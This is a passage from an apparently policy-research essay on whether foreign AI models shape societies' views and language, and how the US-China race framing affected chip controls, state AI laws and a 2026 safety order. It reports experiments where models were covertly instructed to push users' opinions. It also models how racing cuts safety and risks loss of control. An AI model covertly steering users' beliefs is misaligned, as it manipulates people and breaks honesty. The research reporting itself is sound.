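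The usual objection is that governments don't agree on what the rights are. Saudi Arabia abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, partly because of its articles on marriage and on the freedom to change religion. A company that enforces the Declaration is therefore taking a side, though a defender can reply that this is the purpose of a floor. A more practical problem is that most questions don't involve a possible violation of these rights. A list of things the model must not do wouldn't help the woman with the elderly father, for example.

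A model could instead represent several views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this: the model could present the range of reasonable answers, take whichever perspective the user asks for, or match the spread of opinion in a population. The third approach produces the contradictory advice in the table's 48 per cent row. The first would suit the woman better. The model could explain why most lowlanders would take her father in and why most highlanders wouldn't, describe the care homes, and ask her what he wants.

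Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and that decision is political too. If a tenth of the population thinks vaccines are poison, a model that includes their view misleads people, but leaving it out means the model no longer represents everyone. Letting users choose the perspective hands the decision to them, but a user who wants to hear only one side will never hear another. A model also can't always present alternatives. If the woman asks it to arrange the care, it has to either book a place in the care home or order a bed for her spare room.

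The third proposal is to let the public choose the rules, as Anthropic did in its 2023 experiment. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, and it used some of what it learned. It admitted that the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives, but public choice at least gives the rules a source other than the company or the state.

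It also brings back the problem of the 60 to 40 split, because a majority can vote to have its own view taught to everybody. Organisers can guard against this by adopting only rules that win support in every large group, and Anthropic's experiment favoured such principles. In the invented country, "take him in" would fail among the highlanders and "choose a care home" among the lowlanders. A rule telling the model to explain both choices and leave the decision to the family might pass in both groups. Rules with that much support tend to be bland, and they can't settle a question on which the groups want opposite things. The company also writes the ballot and trains the model on the winning rules, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to adopt whatever the public chooses.

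## Does using a foreign model change a society's norms or language?

Pakistan's technology minister fears that young people will absorb the outlook of the foreign chatbots they use. A foreign model could influence a society by changing what people think or how they write and speak. It could also become so widely used that other companies and ministries build on its makers' technical choices. Most experiments so far test effects on opinions and language, usually after a single session.

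### Changing people's opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete assistant, running on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of this group said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those without an assistant.

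The change in opinion was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). It occurred even though people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers had deliberately made the assistant very one-sided, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have less effect.

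A later study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern among 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the effect.

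In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults chatted with models set up to persuade them on political issues. Chatting with GPT-4o changed their views 41 per cent more than reading a message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, only 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained. One of its studies compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional charity fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

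Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, tested whether people resist a model they think is foreign. They told 403 Americans that they would be talking to either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the person's view on government surveillance or social media. People thought the "Chinese" model was less well-meaning and honest, though just as competent, but it persuaded them as well as the "American" one did.

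On average, participants moved about ten points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. All of them had a conversation with the model, so there was no control group to show how much their answers would have changed without one. This makes the ten-point figure uncertain but doesn't affect the comparison between the two labels. The result suggests that telling people where a model comes from would do little to protect them from its influence. It doesn't show what a real Chinese model would do, especially on a subject like Taiwan.

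*DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1, and to one of 12 policy topics. Some discussed the topic with the model, and others were in a control group. The paper tests whether people's views change as they did in earlier deliberative polls, where members of the public discussed the same proposals. That is a reasonable test of healthy influence, but it doesn't measure whether DeepSeek's users move towards values common in China.

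### Changing how people write and speak

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, came closer to testing the cultural claim. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, and others saw short suggestions from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's first food suggestion to the Indians was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas.

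The researchers used software to score how similar the Indian and American texts were, with 1 as the maximum. The average rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. They also trained a program to predict each writer's country. When the writers used AI, the program's accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent overall, and from 82.9 to 60 per cent on the emails. The writers weren't asked about food or festivals in the emails, so the model seems to have changed their style as well as their subjects.

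In one example, an Indian writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi. Another, who used AI, wrote about family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second description is accurate, but it could apply to almost any festival.

The similarity scores compare nearly 7,000 pairs of texts, but only 118 people wrote them, so the result is less certain than it would be if each pair came from different people. The Indians also resisted many of the suggestions. None of them ended up writing about the first celebrity the model proposed, and the share who chose Christmas hardly changed. Three essays by Indians using AI named sushi as a favourite food, compared with none by those writing alone.

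The Americans' writing also became more uniform, so some of the change was towards a general chatbot style. But the Indians' writing moved more towards the Americans' usual style than the Americans' writing did towards the Indians'.

Agarwal and colleagues asked about personal values only to confirm that the two nationalities differed. Participants took the survey after they finished writing, and 36 of the 60 Indians had just used AI. Comparing their answers with those of the other 24 could in principle show whether AI had affected their values, but with so few people, only a very large effect would be detectable.

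Chatbot language also appears in speech when no chatbot is present. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT adds when it edits human writing, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and searched for them in 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classified as unscripted. They estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT based on other words that had followed a similar pattern before its release in November 2022.

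On science and technology podcasts, people used "delve" about 44 per cent more than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. Its use fell to 15 per cent below the expected level after the media made the word famous as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

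Science podcasters may not be typical speakers. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also used science and technology podcasts, on the assumption that their speakers encounter more AI-generated text. The word "meticulous" doesn't express an American value, so picking it up from ChatGPT doesn't make speakers more American, whether they are from India or the United States.

These writing and speech studies were all in English, so they can't test the Ghanaian communications minister's fear that AI will drive out local languages. A Ghanaian student might do her homework in English because the chatbot's Twi is poor, then start writing to her friends in English too. To test this, researchers could record which language bilingual students use before and after they get a chatbot that works well in Twi.

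| Study | Last measurement | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Same sitting | Opinions of social media |
| Liu and colleagues | Immediately after the conversation | Opinions of surveillance or social media |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One month | Opinions on British political issues |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | About four and a half months, for donations | Attitudes and donations |
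| Agarwal and colleagues | Same sitting | Writing style and choice of subject |
| Yakura and colleagues, experiment | Minutes after the game | Word choice |
| Yakura and colleagues, podcasts | More than three years after ChatGPT's release | Word choice |

None of these studies measured whether people adopted the values of the model's home country. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign several thousand Kenyan students to use an American, a Chinese or a locally adapted chatbot for a year. They would survey the students' views on family, religion and government at the start, at the end, and again a year later.

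### Influence through standards and market share

A foreign technical standard can change how people write their language without changing their opinions. In the 1960s, American engineers introduced ASCII, a code for storing text that had no accented letters or Arabic script. Later, Arabic speakers whose computers or phones couldn't display their alphabet wrote Arabic in Latin letters, using numbers such as 3 and 7 for sounds that English lacks. Unicode, an international standard, eventually gave computers a common way to store Arabic script.

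AI has similar standards. Many companies, including Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, accept requests in a format that OpenAI designed. The format contains no political views, and it makes leaving OpenAI easier because customers' programmers have less code to rewrite. A standard that lists forbidden subjects, as China's does, could spread political norms much more directly.

Market share indicates how many people a model might influence. Osaji described Qwen as the most widely adopted open-weight family. It reaches many Russians through Yandex's models, which were built from Qwen's parameters. If those models are also counted as Chinese, Chinese models handled nearly 90 per cent of the text on Yandex's cloud platform in the first half of 2026.

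That figure is a better guide to where the models came from than to how they answer. Yandex trained its models further on its own data, so its users may get different answers from someone using Qwen in China. Developers call such modified versions derivatives. A derivative may give new political answers, or it may be the same model compressed to fit on a laptop. The number of derivatives shows that developers find a model useful, but not that its original values remain.

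Downloads are an even poorer measure of influence. A Kenyan company could download Qwen once and use it to answer half a million customers, while a student's testing program could download the same model 200 times without anybody reading its answers. Download counts also leave out people who use ChatGPT on OpenAI's website. A better measure would include how many people use each model, how often they ask it about social or political questions, and whether they have another source of advice.

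### What films, search engines and TikTok changed

Hollywood films have been popular abroad for about a century, but their effect is hard to separate from that of American music, trade and military power. Almost every country watched them, which leaves few for comparison. Since the 1940s, France has supported its own films with a charge on cinema tickets, including those for American films. It still has a large film industry, so a foreign product can be very popular without replacing the local one, though this doesn't show how much American films changed French values.

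There is better evidence that search engines can affect opinions. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports an experiment in which researchers ranked results to favour one side of a debate about whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of people who held the view their results favoured rose from 135 before searching to 159 afterwards, an increase of 17.8 per cent. This supports Jeanneney's claim that ranking matters. But he feared that ordinary rankings would change a culture over many years, while the researchers deliberately biased the rankings and measured opinions straight after the search.

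TikTok is a closer comparison to chatbots because each user sees different material. For *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly built a copy of the app and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained real videos by influencers who praised China, others contained Chinese state media, and the rest contained unrelated videos.

The influencers made people more favourable towards China, including its culture, economy and political system. The most effective videos generally showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. State media made people's overall view of China less favourable, especially when it criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. Neither kind of video affected whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre.

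If chatbots work similarly, one that praises Chinese railways when someone asks about travel could be more persuasive than one that lectures users about American failures. But participants in the experiment saw far more of this material than they normally would. Incerti and colleagues found that pro-China influencers appear relatively rarely in real feeds, and they don't know how long the effect lasts. They also cite research that found that a Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election had no discernible effect on attitudes.

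The same app carried videos that helped China's image and videos that damaged it, so the nationality of the app's owner did not change people's minds. A chatbot's owner has more control because it trains the model that writes every answer.

### Would the influence last?

The best argument for lasting influence is that a few models talk privately to hundreds of millions of people in much the same way. Someone who reads two newspapers can see that they disagree, but chatbot users rarely see the answers other people get. Yakura and colleagues compare this arrangement to early broadcasting. In their simulation, people copy one another's words, while one speaker never changes. That speaker has much more influence when it is connected to many people, and its words reach people who never talk to it. A chatbot could likewise affect people who don't use one, though real companies do change their models.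 When editing text, OpenAI's later models use "delve" less than people do.

The best argument against the idea that foreign models change a society's norms or language is that users don't simply accept what a model gives them. The Indian writers edited its suggestions, podcast speakers dropped "delve", and Russian businesses use models from several countries. The effects of persuasion also fade. However, the experiments didn't test what happens when someone talks to the same model every week for years.

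The total effect of repeated conversations depends on whether each one's influence keeps fading. Suppose a chatbot moves a student's opinion ten points each month, and four of those points remain a month later. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, the total shift will never exceed about 17 points. If those four points are permanent, her opinion will have moved 54 points after the twelfth monthly conversation. The longer follow-up, in which only 14 per cent of the effect remained, makes continued fading more likely, but it involved different conversations. Ten points a month is also probably too much for a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone.

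A foreign model's influence is most likely to last where people have few alternatives. A lawyer in Nairobi can compare answers from three chatbots and check them in a newspaper, but a child whose school allows only one chatbot may not have that choice. The same may be true of someone whose language only one model handles well.

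## What the framing has changed in law and policy

American politicians and companies cite China in support of so many AI policies that a mention of China proves very little. A company that wants cheaper electricity for its data centres can point out that China builds power stations faster, but it would want cheaper electricity anyway. Four kinds of evidence would help to show that the race framing changed a decision:

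- Timing: an official changed course soon after hearing the argument.
- Drafts: a text changed between versions in the direction the argument recommends.
- Reasons: the officials who decided gave the argument themselves, ideally in private, where they had less need of a respectable excuse.
- Comparison: officials decided differently in similar cases where nobody made the argument. If they usually make the same decision without it, it probably mattered little.

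Two or more of these make a fairly strong case. A public mention of China with nothing else behind it makes a weak one.

### Chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Sullivan was close to the decision and used competition to explain the change of policy, which is fairly strong evidence that the race framing shaped the controls.

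There were other reasons for the rule too. The department justified it mainly by China's military uses of the chips, including work on weapons of mass destruction, and also cited human rights abuses. In 2015, before officials said much about an AI race, Washington had already stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputing centres that it linked to nuclear weapons research. A government worried only about weapons might have restricted some of the same chips in 2022, but would have had less reason to want the largest possible lead.

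The framing also didn't settle which policy to follow, because supporters of containment and of diffusion can both appeal to the race with China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. By November, members of both parties were trying to write tighter chip controls into the annual defence bill.

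### California's safety bill and OpenAI's requests

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to leave the subject to the federal government, arguing that federal rules would protect America's lead in AI and help the country set global standards. Opponents also raised concerns about legal liability, the burden on open-source developers, and companies leaving the state.

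Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so a small model in a dangerous setting would escape regulation. He did not mention China, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. The evidence that the race framing affected his decision is therefore weak. He may have found the argument persuasive without saying so, but his stated objections are enough to explain the veto.

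OpenAI made a much more explicit appeal in March 2025, when the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. The company wanted relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted works, and faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and it presented all three as ways to stay ahead of China. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

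This argument has a gap. A law that made OpenAI pay novelists would raise its costs, but it would keep a novel out of the training data only if the novelist refused to sell. How far American companies would fall behind depends on the price and how many authors refused, and OpenAI gave no estimate of either.

The Trump administration did much of what OpenAI asked on infrastructure and state laws. But Biden had already ordered agencies to speed up AI data centres in January 2025, and Trump had promised deregulation before he took office, so OpenAI may have been asking for things the government already wanted. The copyright request depended most on the argument about China and made less progress. Trump repeated the argument in a speech that July, but the Action Plan didn't include it, and the first court rulings on AI training that year were based on the ordinary legal test for fair use.

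### State AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal. Still, his argument had failed to unite the Republican majority behind the ban, even though they broadly agreed with him about China.

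Cruz tried again that December with the defence bill, and Congress rejected that too. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order to curb state AI laws* reports that Trump has called a national framework necessary to stay ahead of China. When he signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, however, he talked about investment and said companies could not be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". The order's stated aim is "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

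The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold part of about $21 billion in broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". It does not cancel any state law, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains.

The race framing seems to have given politicians another reason to support overriding state AI laws, which the industry already wanted. Technology companies have asked Congress for years to override state privacy laws, without relying on a race with China to justify it. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, though the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* reports that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers,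 argued at a December 2026 debate for consistency across 50 states and lower costs for small businesses.

States have continued to legislate. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois has also passed a frontier law. Jacobs reports in *Trump's executive order seeks to centralize AI regulation at the federal level*, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures of all kinds in 2025.

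These laws show that the argument can't reliably stop regulation, but it may have helped to weaken it. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York's governor also had the RAISE Act changed to resemble SB 53 more closely. Worries about cost could have produced the same changes, so a researcher would need the drafts and lobbying letters that came before each one to find out whether talk of China contributed.

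Colorado is the clearest case of a state giving way. Its 2024 law, which required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems, was the only one that Trump's order named. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had been doubtful about the original law since he signed it, and a lawsuit can sway state lawmakers even if they don't care who leads in AI.

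Proposals in Congress have moved away from overriding state AI laws, the policy that the race argument supports. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses, Trahan released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force. Three days later, the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes this position as bipartisan.

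### The American AI export programme

The race framing supplies the purpose of the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The order's purpose clause, which appears in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), calls for the worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models" to secure "continued technological dominance". A policy clause in the White House text adds the aim of reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department is to invite groups of companies to propose packages that cover the whole AI technology stack.

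Governments promote exports even when there is no race, and the United States has had a bank for that purpose since 1934, so Washington would probably have helped Nvidia and Microsoft find foreign customers anyway. The framing explains the programme's design better than its existence. An ordinary export scheme would support selling chips even to a country that runs Chinese models on them, whereas this one promotes the whole stack in order to keep Chinese models out.

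### The order Trump postponed

The episode with the best evidence took place in May 2026. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company kept it from the public. Banks and officials were alarmed. The White House drafted an order to let the government examine such models early and invited the heads of the largest AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

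The White House called off the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't like parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

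David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser, had called Trump that morning without telling the staff. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had at first signalled that he could accept it. Late the night before the call, he began to object that a voluntary review might become compulsory. He also warned Trump that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China, according to press reports summarised in The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* *The Washington Post* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called to object. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation.

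By the standards set out above, this is strong evidence. The president heard the argument in private, changed course within hours, and gave the same reason in public. But other explanations circulated. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions reports that several chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies. If Trump's real reasons were a dislike of regulation and concern about poor attendance, he might still have preferred to cite China.

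Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement. Gizmodo had published the May draft in full, and the final text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Apart from small edits, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government", the texts differ in two places.

| Provision | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
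| Whom the agencies consult at the Commerce Department | The director of its standards institute, NIST | The Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models are powerful enough to count | The director of the National Security Agency, using a classified test of cyber abilities | The same |
| Whether developers must take part | No, and nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing | The same |

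Both the draft and the signed order count back from a model's release to trusted partners, such as a bank or an electricity company, although Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as a period before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, officials could have had it until 30 May under the draft and can have it until 31 March under the signed order. The public might wait longer in either case.

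Someone worried about speed would want the shorter window. The companies wanted it too, because a model earns little before its release, and some had asked for 14 days. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, however, broadly supported the order. Both the race framing and ordinary commercial pressure could explain the change, and nothing published so far distinguishes between the two explanations.

The draft's voluntary 90-day review threatened the American lead less than Trump's remark implies. A company could decline to take part, or keep training its next model while the government examined the last one. If distillation works as well as Anthropic says, holding a model back would also delay any Chinese laboratory that copies it. The stronger argument against the draft was that a company that volunteered could lose 90 days of sales to a competitor that didn't.

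Views differed on what the 12-day delay had achieved. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won that battle but "lost the war". BGR is a lobbying firm, but the texts support him. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the signed order a major shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Bernie Sanders as saying that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears it gives officials more ways to control AI. By August the administration had finalised the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

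Treasury Secretary Bessent, however, reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked for compulsory testing. The race argument was enough to delay the order in May, but by June it couldn't overcome the alarm about Mythos and the divisions in the Republican coalition.

The race framing may have had its larger effect before anyone wrote the 2026 draft order. Biden's 2023 order had used a defence production law to compel companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. The officials who wrote the 2026 draft wanted early access to dangerous models, but they made that access voluntary and opened the draft with the claim that America leads because it refuses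 to "stifle" innovation. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary cooperation is now the most this administration will accept. If the race framing helped to set that limit, it changed far more than 60 days of access, but showing this would require records of what officials considered and rejected earlier.

### What senators heard

The same arguments had reached Congress well before 2026. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted statements into themes, and three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building AI that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the last theme "AI nationalism", meaning rhetoric that ties AI to national ideals as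 well as the tension between states that Hogarth described.

Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the figure at ten of sixteen. Her own list, however, has 21 names. She classes eight solely as industry, including Altman, Amodei and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, and two academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, partly as industry, which makes ten. Including three former insiders brings the total to 13. The others were mostly academics and representatives of the news media. Industry was the largest group, but the witnesses counted in it disagreed a good deal. Bengio, for example, had signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

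Her examples of AI nationalism are real. William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to balance security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake-detection company, warned them against copying China's state-driven regulation, though he also said that "something needs to be done". Senator Chris Coons was explicit about values, saying that China wanted its AI to reinforce those of the Communist Party and asking how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open societies and democracy.

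Leach argues that industry representatives linked unrestricted development to American values, and that senators then took up the idea. The order of her examples doesn't support this. Coons spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, while she lists Dally as a witness at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons may have heard the idea from companies elsewhere or from the 2021 commission, or he may have thought of it himself.

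She gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each theme appeared, so the study can't show whether AI nationalism was common or became more common. She also doesn't report having a second person code the same passages, which would have tested whether the themes depended on her own reading. The hearings did not turn the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, against regulation. In September 2023 they proposed that a federal body license the developers of advanced models, a much stricter requirement than anything in the 2026 order.

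### Does the wording change what voters want?

Most Americans seem willing to accept some delay. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Gallup ran the survey with a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after his commission ended. The think tank favours American leadership in AI, so it had no obvious interest in this answer. But people who accept a delay in general might not accept one they expect to put China ahead.

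In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether different arguments about AI development change people's views on policy. Some people read a nationalist case for leading in AI, some read about the dangers of an arms race, some read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. They all then rated how much they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

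People who had read about the dangers favoured cooperation over investment. The other groups, including those who had read the nationalist case, supported both about equally. This suggests that warning about an arms race can change opinions, and that the nationalist message had less effect than its users might hope. But the experiment is old, measured opinions immediately after people read the texts, and asked about military spending, not rules for companies.

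It also didn't separate the race framing from the values framing. A new experiment could ask three groups of voters about a 90-day safety review. The first group would be told only that the review would delay new models. The second would also read that China might take the lead, and the third would read, in addition, that Chinese models might then spread the Communist Party's values. If support fell by the same amount in the second and third groups, mentioning values would have had no additional effect.

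### Values, security or trade?

Values had little influence on most of these decisions. The chip controls were mainly about military power. The government also objected to human rights abuses, which is an argument from values, but its concern was what the Chinese state would do with the chips, not what a Chinese chatbot would tell an American. The campaigns against state laws were mostly about cost and investment. The May draft and the June order both call for "global AI dominance", but neither mentions China, democracy or values, and both address the danger of hacking.

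Values are more visible in the export order, which refers to "governance models", but its purpose and policy clauses mention neither democracy nor human rights. They divide countries into allies and adversaries, and a friendly monarchy counts as an ally. A government that mainly wanted to spread democratic values could refuse to subsidise sales to a ministry that planned to use the system to track dissidents.

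In *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*, Von Thun and Stienon go further and argue that policies built around "winning" threaten the democratic values they are supposed to defend, because they risk leaving a few companies in control of the technology. The attempts to override state laws give this argument some support. Elected legislatures passed those laws, and after Congress declined to set them aside, the administration tried to do so, partly in the name of beating an authoritarian rival.

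The values framing has changed the law much more directly in countries that regulate what a model may answer, such as Russia and China, than in the United States. The nearest US equivalent is the federal procurement order against "woke" AI, which targets the political views of other Americans.

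## Does the framing make AI development less safe?

A government that believes it is in a race may cut precautions to move faster. If it also fears its rival's values, it may accept more danger to stop the rival from winning. Nobody can test this experimentally, because the feared accident, losing control of a very capable AI, might happen only once. The evidence consists of a formal model, arguments about when racing makes sense, and some decisions by companies and governments in 2026.

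### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

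Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win instead of a perfectly safe rival.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The runner-up can still win if its safety level is lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, overtaking gives the runner-up a chance of success just under *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to it. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can keep its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without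 giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Value to the runner-up of overtaking, or of letting the leader win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60 per cent |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | None |

The model is useful for showing how the lead and enmity affect safety, but its percentages aren't forecasts, because it assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

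### Enmity and the size of the lead

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They don't discuss the values framing or chip controls, but their formula can be applied to both. The values framing may raise enmity (*e*), because a foreign victory looks much worse if it would also spread the winner's political system. Chip controls aim to widen the lead (Δ). Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety work, a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

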